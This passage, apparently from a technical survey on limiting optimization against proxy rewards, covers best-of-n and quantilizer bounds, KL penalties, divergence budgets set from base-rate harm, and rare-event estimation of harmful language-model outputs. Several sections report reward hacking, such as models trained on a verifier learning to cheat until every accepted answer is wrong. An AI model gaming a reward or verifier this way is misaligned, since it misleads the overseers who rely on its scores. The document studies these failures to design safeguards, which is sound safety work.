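Dividing the integral by t₀ⁿ doesn't change its sign. The resulting integrand is positive below t₀, where it shrinks as n grows because t/t₀ is less than 1, and negative above t₀, where it grows in magnitude. The divided integral can therefore only decrease as n grows, so it changes sign at most once, from positive to negative, and the average has at most one peak.

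In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, the true reward is proportional to t¹²(1 − t), where t is the percentile of the proxy score written as a fraction, so the reward is highest at the 92nd percentile. With the maximum reward scaled to 1, selecting the draw with the highest proxy score gives an average true reward of 0.19 for one draw, 0.68 for 12 or 13 draws, 0.27 for 100 and 0.03 for 1,000. The average peaks at 12 or 13 draws, where the KL divergence from the base distribution is about 1.6 nats.

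They also propose best-of-Poisson, a version of best-of-n with a random number of draws. The user draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, generates that many outputs and keeps the best. This makes the strength of selection continuous, and the density ratio is

(μt + 1) · e^(μ(t−1))

The exponential factor makes this density close to an exponential tilt of t. At the same average percentile, best-of-Poisson has a KL divergence at most 0.007 nats higher than the tilt. The density ratio for best-of-Poisson is largest at t = 1, where it equals μ + 1, the average number of draws. Expected harm is therefore at most (μ + 1)·h, the same bound as for best-of-n with that many draws.

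Their procedure for finding the peak, HedgeTune, needs a sample of outputs with both a proxy score and a true score. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles, estimates the slope of the average true reward and searches for the strength at which the slope is zero. The true scores could come from a judge that is too expensive to run on every answer. The curve may have more than one turning point, so it is safer to calculate the whole curve from the same sample.

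In one test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and reversed the proxy scores of the highest-scoring ones. With both best-of-n and best-of-Poisson, true reward rose and then fell as selection got stronger, and HedgeTune found the peaks. Even when only the top 5% had reversed scores, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen strength did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 draws.

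They then trained small proxies on the choices of a gold reward model, using between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. They tested each proxy on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. As the number of draws grew, the true reward rose and then fell with some proxies and fell from the start with others. In a few runs it fell or stayed flat at first, then rose once the number of draws was large. For a given number of draws, best-of-n has essentially the same KL divergence whichever proxy ranks the answers, so the divergence couldn't even predict whether selection would help or hurt.

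A sample of true scores fixes this for average quality, but it has to be large. Under best-of-1,000 selection, nearly all the weight falls on the top 1% of outputs, so only about ten of 1,000 sampled pairs are useful. Sampling is even less useful for rare harm. If 1 accepted plan in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none.

### How much divergence the data can support

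Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the useful amount of KL divergence depends on the number of comparisons behind the proxy. In their model, answers have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ. A chooser sees M comparisons, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With a KL budget of K nats, its gain is at most

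σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

The first limit, from K, is the sub-Gaussian bound. The second holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The chooser has no information about the rest, so it can do no better than pick the best of the relevant ones.

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1/1,000, the second limit is 6.4 nats, the KL divergence from taking the best of about 1,600 draws. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the limit to 8.7 nats but increases the maximum gain by only 17%.

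In the model, a chooser that makes the best use of the data never loses quality from a larger budget, because it can leave the extra unused. The gain levels off, so the model explains why optimization stops helping but not why it does damage. The damage has to come from a proxy that gives wrong scores with high confidence to answers outside its data.

To test the effect of M, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the peak gold score over up to 8,192 draws. For the smallest proxies trained on accurate labels, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M.

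However, plain ln M explained 99.0%. The square root did significantly better for the two larger proxy sizes with accurate labels, but the difference was not statistically significant for the smallest proxies. Results were similar for exponential tilting, and the fit was slightly worse when about a third of the labels were wrong. The experiment supports slow growth as the amount of data increases, but it involved no trained policies or human raters.

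### KL penalties in recent training runs

Developers have not settled whether to limit divergence. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent work, including work on the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models, leaves out the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the model's divergence from P is unlimited, so the earlier bounds apply only if someone measures the divergence after training.

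Experiments that compare divergence penalties have had mixed results. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on another language model's scores, with penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was about equally bad at every weight. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' result, but it doesn't show that divergence has no effect, because a large reward can outweigh a fixed penalty, as it did in the silent-teacher experiment.

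*iADD* (2026), a study of image generators, found that a KL penalty reduced exploitation of the reward, though a method without the penalty achieved a better balance of reward and variety. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) argues that a penalty works well only if the reference policy or the proxy is already good. Otherwise, a strong penalty keeps the model close to the reference policy's poor behaviour, and a weak one lets it exploit the proxy.

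*Wrong the Same Way* studies training on a verifier's verdicts. In one experiment, training was reducing the share of wrong answers among those the verifier accepted, and a strong KL penalty cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% by pulling the model back towards its original mix of right and wrong answers. Under other settings, training without a penalty ended with every accepted answer wrong. The model moved away from its starting point both when it was learning the task and when it was learning to cheat, so a rising KL divergence alone could not have distinguished the two.

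## Setting a budget from base-rate harm and required performance

A designer can set a budget using the quantilizer's bound, under which k bits of max-divergence multiply the base-rate harm by at most 2^k. k must be small enough to keep that bound within the harm people will tolerate, but large enough for the process to do the task. A safe budget can't be taken from a curve measured in another experiment, because divergence alone doesn't predict how much harm a process will cause.

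### The window

Let ε be the highest chance of harm that people will tolerate from one selected output. The bound keeps the chance of harm at or below ε if 2^k · h ≤ ε, which means

k ≤ log₂(ε/h)

Let g be the probability that an output drawn from P is good enough for the task. The limit on density ratios applies to good outputs as well as harmful ones, so a process with a budget of k bits produces a good one with probability at most 2^k · g. To be certain of producing one, it needs

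k ≥ log₂(1/g)

Some k satisfies both conditions only if h/g ≤ ε. If every harmful output is also good enough for the task, h/g is the probability that a randomly chosen good output is harmful. If no k satisfies both conditions, the task isn't necessarily dangerous, because the harmful outputs may score badly, and selection would then avoid them. We can't tell whether they do from h and g alone.

In the running example, h is 1 in 10,000. If people tolerate a 1% chance of harm, the budget is log₂(100) = 6.64 bits.

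| Accepted plans that are good enough | Bits needed | Bound on the chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3.32 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.64 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.97 | 0.1 |

The task just fits if 1 accepted plan in 100 is good enough. At 1 in 1,000, the window is empty.

Retrying doesn't get around this. A process limited to 6.64 bits can produce a plan from the top 1 in 1,000 at most one time in ten. If someone reruns it until such a plan appears, discarding the others adds 3.32 bits of selection at that rate, and the harm bound for the plan they use is 0.1 again.

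A KL budget for the same ε would have to be far smaller, about 0.05 bits here, so all budgets in this section are in bits of max-divergence.

### When the window is empty

One remedy is a better base distribution. If a new generator writes good enough plans ten times as often as the old one, and harmful plans no more often, the 1-in-1,000 task becomes a 1-in-100 task and fits the budget. But training or prompting a generator to write higher-scoring plans is itself selection, and may make harmful plans more common. If good enough and harmful plans both become ten times as common, h/g stays the same. The designer therefore has to measure h again for the new generator.

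Another remedy is a stricter verifier. Suppose the hospital adds a rule about scans to its specification. The rule rejects a fifth of the plans that used to pass, including 95% of the harmful ones and 10% of the good enough ones. The harm rate falls to 1 in 160,000, which allows 10.64 bits. Now 1 in 889 accepted plans is good enough, so the task needs 9.80 bits, and the window is open. The rule multiplied h/g by 0.05/0.9, the share of harmful plans that still pass divided by the share of good enough plans that do. A rule that rejected both kinds equally often would not widen the window, however strict it was.

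The designer can also lower the target. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 1 in 1,000 plans score at least 3.09 standard deviations above average, and the top 1 in 100 at least 2.33. Lowering the target from 3.09 to 2.33 reduces the selection needed by 3.32 bits.

### How many clean samples a budget takes

The budget requires an upper limit on h. The simplest way to get one is to draw N outputs from P and inspect them. If the true harm rate is h, the chance that all N are harmless is (1 − h)^N, or about e^(−hN). This is 5% when hN is about 3. So if all N outputs are harmless, the 95% upper limit on h is about 3/N.

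Putting 3/N in place of h gives a budget of log₂(εN/3) bits. For ε = 1%:

| Clean samples | Upper limit on h | Budget (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 6.64 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 11.70 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 21.67 |

Each extra bit of selection doubles the number of samples to inspect. With ε = 1%, someone has to inspect 300 outputs for every draw in a best-of-n selection. Anyone who has inspected a million plans and found them all harmless could use the best one, so inspecting them is worthwhile only if the designer will reuse the budget for many later choices from the same P.

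In the running example, a million samples would contain about 100 harmful plans. The 95% upper limit on h would then be about 118 in a million, and using that limit lowers the budget from 6.64 bits to 6.40.

The limit is wrong up to one time in twenty. Lowering that to one time in 1,000 replaces the 3 with 6.9 and reduces the budget by 1.2 bits. If inspectors notice only half of the harmful plans, the limit doubles and the budget shrinks by one bit. An inspector who only checks the written rules will find no harmful plans, because every accepted plan already obeys those rules.

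Clean samples limit the probability of harm but not its average size. Suppose 1 plan in 100 million causes a loss of $10 billion. This adds $100 to the average loss per plan, but a million samples would miss it 99% of the time. If the loss were $10 trillion, it would add $100,000 to the average, and the samples would be just as likely to miss it. Sampling can't bound the average of a harm that has no maximum, because any number of samples could miss an event that is rare but large enough to dominate the average. If no plan can lose more than $1 billion, a million samples without a loss limit the average to about $3,000, and ten bits of selection can raise that limit to about $3.1 million.

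### Events too rare to sample

With ε = 1%, a 20-bit budget requires a harm rate below about 1 in 100 million, which would take more than 300 million clean samples to show. Researchers have looked for ways to estimate such rates with fewer samples.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often a particular token would be a small language model's top prediction on random inputs. They measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion samples per input type, chose tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each method only 65,536 model calls.

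Wu and Hilton's most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws from another distribution, R, that makes the event more common, and counts each occurrence as P(x)/R(x) instead of 1. If R makes an output 1,000 times as likely as P does, each occurrence counts as 1/1,000, so the estimate is correct on average. A different method splits the model's internal activations into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines n samples into n² artificial ones. It was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than plain sampling, and it doesn't require an example of the event. Wu and Hilton point out that nobody can find an input that produces a given output of SHA-256, a cryptographic function, though it is easy to estimate how rare such an input is.

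Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, retested these methods on the same data. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no examples and gave an estimate of exactly zero. The original evaluation had adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. The recombination method avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. It scored better than the recombination method when they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, but worse when they penalized underestimates heavily.

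Underestimating the base-rate harm h is more dangerous than overestimating it. An estimate ten times too low allows 3.3 bits too many, and an estimate of zero allows unlimited selection. An estimate ten times too high only makes the budget 3.3 bits smaller than necessary.

Later work estimates the rate of harmful answers to a fixed prompt, which is closer to the running example. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's activations to make it less safe, sampled from the altered model, and reweighted the answers to estimate the original model's rate. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. Llama 3.1 8B's most predictable answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful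 answer in 10,000 samples. Rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the rate by several orders of magnitude, so a budget based on one wording may be far too large for another.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probabilities of the rarest events so far. The method adjusts the model's weights to make the event more common, and penalizes the altered model for moving too far from the original. On GPT-2, a small and old language model, 128 samples after this training gave estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million. On average across these events, 95% of repeated estimates were within 1.2 orders of magnitude of the truth, a factor of 16, so a cautious designer would subtract 4 bits from the budget. The altered model may also learn to produce only the most easily found versions of the event, which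 usually makes the estimate too low.

All the importance-sampling methods require someone to define the event in advance, so they can show that delayed scans are rare but can't estimate the rate of a harm nobody has thought of. Inspecting random samples is much less efficient, but an inspector may notice something unexpected.

### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

A system that answers many prompts has a different h for each one, and the riskiest prompt may not be in the test set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) estimate that prompt's risk by extrapolation. For each test prompt, they measure the probability p that the model responds with the harmful behaviour. They assume that −ln p for the riskiest prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, and fit that factor to the ten riskiest test prompts.

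Suppose −ln p is 20 for the riskiest of 100 prompts and 16 for the riskiest of 1,000. Multiplying the number of prompts by ten multiplies −ln p by 0.8, so the forecast for 100,000 prompts is 16 × 0.8² = 10.24. The probability of harm rises from about 1 in 9 million for the riskiest of 1,000 prompts to about 1 in 28,000 for the riskiest of 100,000. With ε = 1%, the budget for the riskiest prompt falls from 16.4 bits to 8.1.

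Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the numbers of prompts and models they tried, 72% were within that range, and 34% were too low. The method assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which is unlikely if people adapt their prompts to get around the model's safeguards.

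### Choosing the fraction from data

A designer might instead try several fractions s and keep the one that works best, but can't tell from the score which one that is. When Carey used smaller fractions of the demonstrations in the Mountain Car game, the flawed reward kept rising, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation on the real goal.

In the forum post *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Jeremy Gillen argues for setting s from the reliability of the score rather than from a tolerated cost, because "we don't know how much cost is too much". A designer can estimate that reliability by comparing the score with people's ratings on data held back from training.

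In a simple version, which Taylor had already worked out, the score differs from the true value by at most m on average under P. The quantilizer's bound applies to this error just as it does to harm, so the average error in the top fraction s is at most m/s. The average true value is therefore at least the average score minus m/s. If scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the top fraction has an average score of 1 − s/2, which guarantees a true value of at least

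1 − s/2 − m/s

The guaranteed value is largest when s = √(2m), where m is the average error. An average error of 0.005 gives s = 0.1 and a guaranteed value of 0.90. If the error is a hundred times smaller, s is 0.01 and the guaranteed value is 0.99, so a more reliable score justifies more selection.

Gillen replaces the single score with a learned probability distribution over each option's true value and a limit on how badly that distribution fits the truth on ordinary options. Selection loosens the limit by a factor of up to 1/s. The designer chooses the selection rule with the best worst case across all sets of true values that the loosened limit allows. This rule is often a quantilizer, but it sometimes also drops the highest-scoring options when their scores are too uncertain.

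Provable limits on the error of a learned score can be very loose. Gillen cites a limit of 16% on the error rate of an image classifier whose true rate was about 1.8%. In the simple version, overstating m by that factor makes s three times as large and wastes 1.6 bits. Held-out ratings give a tighter limit, but only for errors that the raters can recognise.

Commenters on the post raised several objections:

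- One said that the method limits the damage from Goodhart's law without removing it, since selection still favours options with overestimated scores. Gillen agreed, but expected the remaining damage to stay constant as the score improves and the selection gets stronger.
- The same commenter worried that people would always be tempted to optimize a little more. Each step would seem harmless, and they would discover the threshold only after crossing it. Gillen thought a calculated s might be slightly harder to tamper with than one set by hand.
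- Another pointed out that almost any way of restraining an optimizer, including a KL penalty, is the best response to some worst-case problem. The important question is whether the worst case matches the one people face. Gillen agreed, and argued that overestimated scores are the right worst case to guard against.
- A third doubted that the method would work for long plans, because a series of individually likely actions can be very unlikely as a whole. Gillen's post proposes choosing each action conditional on the earlier ones, which is correct in principle. The planner would then have to know, at each step, how likely each action is to lead to a plan in the selected fraction, and this is hard to calculate.

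The method also still requires a judgement about how much harm is too much. Raters make that judgement when they score plans, perhaps without realising it. Gillen assumes that the true value lies between 0 and 1. If raters give a perfect plan 1, a mediocre plan 0.5 and a plan that kills patients 0, the method treats one perfect plan and one deadly plan as equal to two mediocre ones.

### Who chooses the tolerance

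We can measure h and g, but choosing ε requires a judgement about which risks are worth taking. Each doubling of ε adds one bit to the budget, so whoever chooses ε largely decides how hard the system may optimize.

Whoever chooses ε should not benefit from a larger budget. In the running example, raising ε from 1% to 10% makes the budget large enough for a task that needs the top 1 in 1,000 plans, so a manager whose bonus depends on savings has a reason to find 10% acceptable. In the hospital, the people responsible for patients' safety should choose ε after consulting the patients who would bear the risk, and before learning how many bits the task needs.

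They also have to decide whether ε applies to each plan or to a whole year. If it is 1% per plan, a hospital that adopts 12 plans a year accepts up to a 12% chance of at least one harmful plan. To keep the yearly chance to 1%, each plan's chance can be at most 1 in 1,200, which allows only 3.06 bits. The task fits within that budget only if at least about 1 accepted plan in 8 is good enough.

A single ε also treats a delayed scan and a death alike, so it is better to set a tolerance for each kind of harm and use the smallest budget that results. Suppose the hospital tolerates a 1% chance of delayed scans but only a 1 in 100,000 chance that a plan causes a death. Its million sampled plans included about 100 that delayed scans and none that caused a death. The tolerance for delayed scans allows about 6.4 bits. For deaths, the samples show only that the rate is probably below 3 in a million,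 which allows 1.74 bits. The hospital's budget is therefore 1.74 bits, and raising the limit for deaths to 6.4 bits would take about 25 million more samples without a death.

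## Estimating and certifying the divergence

A budget of 6.64 bits limits harm only if the process stays within it, so someone has to check the divergence. An estimate is probably close to the true value, while a certificate is an upper limit with a known chance of being wrong. The bound on harm needs a certificate, because an estimate of the max-divergence that is 3 bits too low makes the bound eight times too low.

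A limit on the divergence is easiest to certify when the way the process works guarantees it, and it is often impossible to certify from outputs alone.

### Limits that hold by construction

As earlier sections showed, choosing one of n draws from P can't make any output more than n times as likely. The same limit holds for any set of outputs A, such as the plans that delay urgent scans, because the chance that at least one draw is in A is at most the sum of the n separate chances:

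Q(A) ≤ n · P(A)

Best-of-100 therefore fits a 6.64-bit budget without anyone calculating a probability. The draws don't need to be independent, but each draw, taken by itself, has to follow P, and the process has to return the chosen draw unchanged. If a hospital drafts 100 plans, picks one and then edits it, the limit doesn't cover the edited plan.

Rejection sampling draws from P repeatedly, accepts each output x with some probability r(x), and returns the first one it accepts. Let a be the overall acceptance rate, which is the average of r under P. A single try produces an accepted plan from A with probability E_P[r · 1_A], which is at most P(A). Among accepted plans, the share from A is therefore

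Q(A) = E_P[r · 1_A] / a ≤ P(A)/a

An acceptance rate of 1 in 100 again gives 6.64 bits. Here the draws must be independent, because a generator that reacts to earlier rejections no longer follows P. Certification also requires measuring a, which can be done by counting accepted and total draws. If the process accepted 1,000 of 100,000 draws, the 95% lower limit on a is about 0.0095, which raises the certified divergence from 6.64 bits to 6.72.

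Both limits are relative to the distribution that the process actually samples, which may differ from the one whose harm rate people measured. For example, sampling a language model at a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even likelier. Suppose an answer consists of 1,000 choices between a token with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, the first token's probability rises to 0.988, and the most common answer becomes about e^93 times as likely. If inspectors measured h at a temperature of 1 and the process samples at 0.5, best-of-100 is still within 6.64 bits of the distribution it samples from, but nobody knows that distribution's harm rate.

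A tighter limit is available when outputs repeat. An output with probability ε under P appears among n independent draws with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, so its density ratio is at most

(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ) / ε

Beirami and colleagues prove that the average logarithm of this quantity, over the outputs that best-of-n returns, is an upper bound on the KL divergence. If every output is very improbable, this bound is about 1 nat higher than the usual best-of-n formula, so they also propose a tighter version and conjecture that its average is an upper bound too. They have not proved this, but tens of thousands of numerical tests support it.

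### When both probabilities are known

Anyone who has both the base model and the optimized model can calculate the density ratio of a particular answer from the token probabilities. They can't calculate the KL divergence exactly, because it is a sum over every possible answer.

The usual estimate draws answers from Q and averages ln(Q(x)/P(x)). *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) explains that this estimate is correct on average but noisy, and can even be negative. A common remedy adds P(x)/Q(x) − 1 to each term. The added amount averages zero under Q, provided Q can produce every answer P can, and it makes every term nonnegative. But it is very large for an answer that is much likelier under P than under Q, so the variance of the estimate can be unbounded.

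Amini and colleagues still sample answers, but they replace the log ratio of each chosen token with the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that point. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews, this gave the most stable estimates of the methods they tried.

They also state that the token-by-token estimate never has higher variance than the usual one. This is true for each token but not always for the total. Suppose answers consist of two tokens, each 0 or 1, and P makes all four answers equally likely. Let Q be P without the answer 11. Each remaining answer has a density ratio of 4/3, so the usual estimate gives the correct 0.29 nats from a single sample. The token-by-token estimate gives 0.06 nats for two of the answers and 0.75 for the third. For a process that keeps a top fraction of P, the usual estimate is exact, and the token-by-token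 estimate adds noise.

Neither estimate certifies the divergence. Suppose a model copies Llama except that 1 time in 1,000 it writes the adversarial sequence that Kwa and colleagues found, which Llama would write with probability e^(−1,339.7). The KL divergence is about 1.33 nats, and nearly all of it comes from that sequence. A sample of 100 answers would miss the sequence about nine times in ten, and the estimated divergence would then be about 0.

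Certifying the KL divergence itself requires a limit on the largest possible log ratio, which can be very large. If P gives every token a probability of at least e^(−20), the log ratio of a 200-token answer could still be as high as 4,000 nats. With that limit, Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average, requires about 24 million samples to certify the divergence to within about one nat.

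It is much cheaper to certify a cap on the density ratio that ignores a small probability δ, as in differential privacy. Fix a cap, e^D, and draw M answers from Q. If none has a ratio above the cap, then with 95% confidence at most about 3/M of Q's probability lies above it, by the same reasoning that turned clean samples into a limit on h. Harmful answers below the cap have a total probability of at most e^D · h, so

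Q(harm) ≤ e^D · h + 3/M

In the running example, none of the 3,000 answers has a ratio above 90, which limits the chance of harm to 0.009 + 0.001, or 1%. A computer can check the ratios, so nobody has to read the answers. The certificate covers only the mix of prompts in the sample.

Many recent models write a chain of reasoning before they answer, and users may see only the answer. The probability of an answer is then a sum over every chain that could lead to it, which is infeasible to calculate, but the probability of a single chain-answer pair is easy to calculate. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence over answers is at most the divergence over pairs, so a cap on the divergence over pairs also protects against harmful answers. This bound may be very loose. If training taught the model to reason in French but left its answers unchanged, the divergence over pairs could be hundreds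 of bits even though the divergence over answers was zero.

Image generators called diffusion models have a similar hidden history. They start from random noise and clean it up in many steps, and at each step a network predicts the average of the next image and the sampler adds fresh noise. Nobody can easily calculate the probability of the final image, but the whole path from noise to image has a simple density. If both models start from the same noise and add noise with standard deviation σ_t at step t, the KL divergence between their paths is

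Σ_t E_Q[ ‖μ_Q − μ_P‖² / (2σ_t²) ]

where μ_Q and μ_P are the two networks' predictions. This is the chain rule applied to normal distributions, and it is an upper limit on the divergence between the final images. Suppose an image has 3,072 color values and optimization shifts each prediction by 1% of σ_t. Each step adds 0.15 nats, so 50 steps add 7.7. Some samplers add no noise after the start, and for them the formula gives no finite limit.

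### Building the limit into the sampler

Someone who controls the sampler can enforce a KL budget during sampling instead of checking the divergence afterwards. The silent-teacher policies of Cohen and colleagues stayed within their budget this way, because the software tracked how much divergence each token used. By the chain rule, if no conversation can exceed the budget, the total divergence can't exceed it either.

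The same bookkeeping can enforce a max-divergence budget of B nats. The sampler keeps a running total r of the log ratios of the tokens it has chosen so far, and at each step it chooses from a distribution Q_t that satisfies

Q_t(x) ≤ e^(B−r) · P_t(x)

for every token x, where P_t is the base model's next-token distribution. Whichever token comes up, the new total is at most B. The sampler can always meet this condition by copying P. Every complete answer therefore has a density ratio of at most e^B, and expected harm is at most e^B · h. When the sampler picks a token that it has made less likely than P does, the total falls and it can diverge more later.

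The agent that never asks for confirmation uses 0.01 nats per step. With a budget of 6.64 bits, or 4.61 nats, it could work for 460 steps without asking. After that it would have to ask as often as the base policy does.

The guarantee depends on the software using the right base model, and the sampler has to run both models at every token. The guarantee covers one complete sequence, so resetting the budget partway through a task would allow another B nats.

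### When only samples are available

For some processes, nobody can calculate the probability of an outcome, such as a human planner writing a particular plan or a traffic policy leading to a particular arrangement of cars. People then estimate the divergence from samples of P and Q.

If there are only a few kinds of output, we can estimate the divergence by counting how often each kind appears in samples from P and Q and putting the frequencies into the formula. The estimate is infinite if a kind appears in the sample from Q but not in the sample from P. In *Estimation of KL Divergence*, Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016) avoid this by adding a fraction of a sample to every count from P.

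For richer outputs, people train a neural network to guess whether an output came from P or Q. With equally many samples of each, the ideal network's odds in favour of Q equal the density ratio, so the average log odds over outputs from Q estimate the KL divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues used such a network for their occupancy penalty. Another method uses the Donsker–Varadhan inequality in the form

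KL(Q‖P) ≥ E_Q[f] − ln E_P[e^f]

which holds for every bounded function f. A network plays the part of f, and training makes the right side as large as possible.

For continuous quantities, such as blood sugar, nearest-neighbour methods compare the distances from each Q sample to its closest neighbours in the two samples. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions* (2020) finds that, under its assumptions, their error shrinks at nearly the best possible rate as the samples grow. Bu and colleagues point out that such methods rely on probabilities varying smoothly, so that nearby samples are informative. The probabilities of separate plans need not vary smoothly.

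Without further assumptions, no method can turn samples into a certified upper limit. Suppose a method takes n samples from Q and reports an upper limit on KL(Q‖P) that is right at least 95% of the time. Compare two situations:

- Q is identical to P, so the divergence is 0.
- Q copies P, except that with probability 0.01/n it produces a plan that P can never produce. The divergence is infinite.

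The n samples contain no impossible plan at least 99% of the time, and then the two situations can't be told apart. When the divergence is infinite, every finite limit is wrong, so a valid method can report one at most 5% of the time. It can therefore report one at most 6% of the time when Q is identical to P. The other 94% of the time or more, it has to report no limit. This is true even if P is known exactly, because the missing information is about Q.

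Liu and colleagues' guarantee for the max-min policy holds only if the policy never enters a situation that the reference policy never reaches. Nothing limits how bad the true reward could be in such situations, and no number of samples can confirm that the policy avoids them.

Uncertainty about P causes a similar problem. In an example from Bu and colleagues, Q chooses between two outcomes with equal probability, and P gives the first outcome a probability of either e^(−s) or 1/(2s). If s is one million, the KL divergence is about 500,000 nats with e^(−s) and 6.6 nats with 1/(2s). In 10,000 samples from P, the first outcome would not appear with e^(−s), and there is a 99.5% chance that it would not appear with 1/(2s) either. Bu and colleagues prove that every estimator has infinite worst-case squared error, whatever the sample size, even with only two possible outcomes. Han, Jiao and Weissman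 (2016) independently found the same result in *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions*.

We can estimate the KL divergence if we know that no density ratio exceeds some number f. With k kinds of output, both papers find that the best estimators need on the order of k/ln k samples from Q and k·f/ln k from P. For 1,000 kinds of plan and a largest ratio of 1,024, that is about 150,000 samples from P, up to a constant factor, while simple counting needs about a million. But if we know f, we already have a certificate that the divergence of every order is at most log f. The samples only help us estimate how far below log f the KL divergence is.

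A designer can get an upper bound on the divergence from samples alone by choosing Q after seeing them. For example, a hospital could sort n of a planner's past plans into K kinds and let Q pick the kind of a randomly chosen past plan. According to *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025), Agrawal showed that if P is the planner's true distribution, KL(Q‖P) is then at most on the order of (K + ln(1/δ))/n nats with confidence 1 − δ. With 1,000 kinds and 100,000 records, that is about 0.01 nats. The bound holds because Q never picks a kind of plan that the planner didn't produce. However, this Q only imitates the planner, and any selection on top of it uses more of the divergence budget.

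### Proving that a process has gone too far

Samples can sometimes prove that the divergence is at least a certain amount, which is useful for warning that it is large. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) shows that there is a limit to how large a divergence can be proved this way. If a method computes a lower bound on KL(Q‖P) from N samples of P, and the bound is correct with probability 1 − δ for any P and Q, then with probability at least 1 − 4δ the bound is at most ln N nats, or log₂ N bits, even if the method has complete knowledge of Q.

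The proof replaces P with a mixture,

P′ = (1 − 1/N) · P + (1/N) · Q

No output is more than N times as likely under Q as under P′, so KL(Q‖P′) is at most ln N. A valid method given samples from P′ therefore reports more than ln N with probability at most δ. But with probability at least 1/4, all N samples from P′ come from its P part, and they are then indistinguishable from samples of P. So on samples from P, the method reports more than ln N with probability at most 4δ, since otherwise it would do so on samples from P′ with probability above δ.

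Proving that a process has exceeded 6.64 bits therefore takes at least 100 samples from P, and proving 30 bits takes at least about a billion. More may be needed, since the theorem gives only an upper limit on what a given number of samples can prove. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same limit for the case where only samples from both distributions are available.

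The theorem also gives reason to doubt neural estimates based on the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. Rare outputs can dominate the average of e^f under P, and a sample will usually miss them. A network can then make f large on the sampled outputs from Q and zero on those from P, which can put the estimate far above the true divergence. Belghazi and colleagues, who introduced a popular estimator of this kind, claimed that the number of samples it needs grows only polynomially. McAllester and Stratos trace the claim to a misuse of Hoeffding's inequality, and the corrected bound grows exponentially.

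The ceiling disappears if P's probabilities are known. Suppose someone picks a set of answers in advance to which P gives a total probability of e^(−1,000), and then 100 answers sampled from Q all fall in the set. With 95% confidence, Q gives the set a probability of at least 0.97, so the divergence is at least about 970 nats.

A developer who can sample from someone else's optimized model, but can't see its probabilities, could also train a model M to imitate it. Then

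KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[ln(M(x)/P(x))] + KL(Q‖M)

The last term is never negative, so the average log ratio of M to P on fresh samples tends to be too low, by an amount that depends on how poorly M approximates Q. McAllester and Stratos recommend a related method for mutual information. It has no guarantee, but in their experiments it gave more realistic large values than the lower-bound estimators did.

### Predicting harm by reweighting

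Someone who has already inspected many outputs from P might hope to predict Q's expected harm without running Q at all. Importance sampling, which the last section used to estimate h, can do this by weighting the harm of each output from P by its density ratio:

(1/n) · Σ c(x_i) · Q(x_i)/P(x_i)

An accurate estimate may take an enormous sample. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove that the number of samples needed is roughly e^KL(Q‖P), if the log ratio stays close to its average for most outputs from Q. That is about 1,000 samples at 10 bits of divergence, a million at 20 and a billion at 30.

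To see why, let L be the KL divergence in nats. Most outputs from Q have a density ratio near e^L, so their total probability under P is only about e^(−L). A sample much smaller than e^L probably contains none of them. All its weights are then small, and even the estimate of Q's total probability, which should be 1, comes out near 0. A sample much larger than e^L contains enough of Q's typical outputs for a good estimate.

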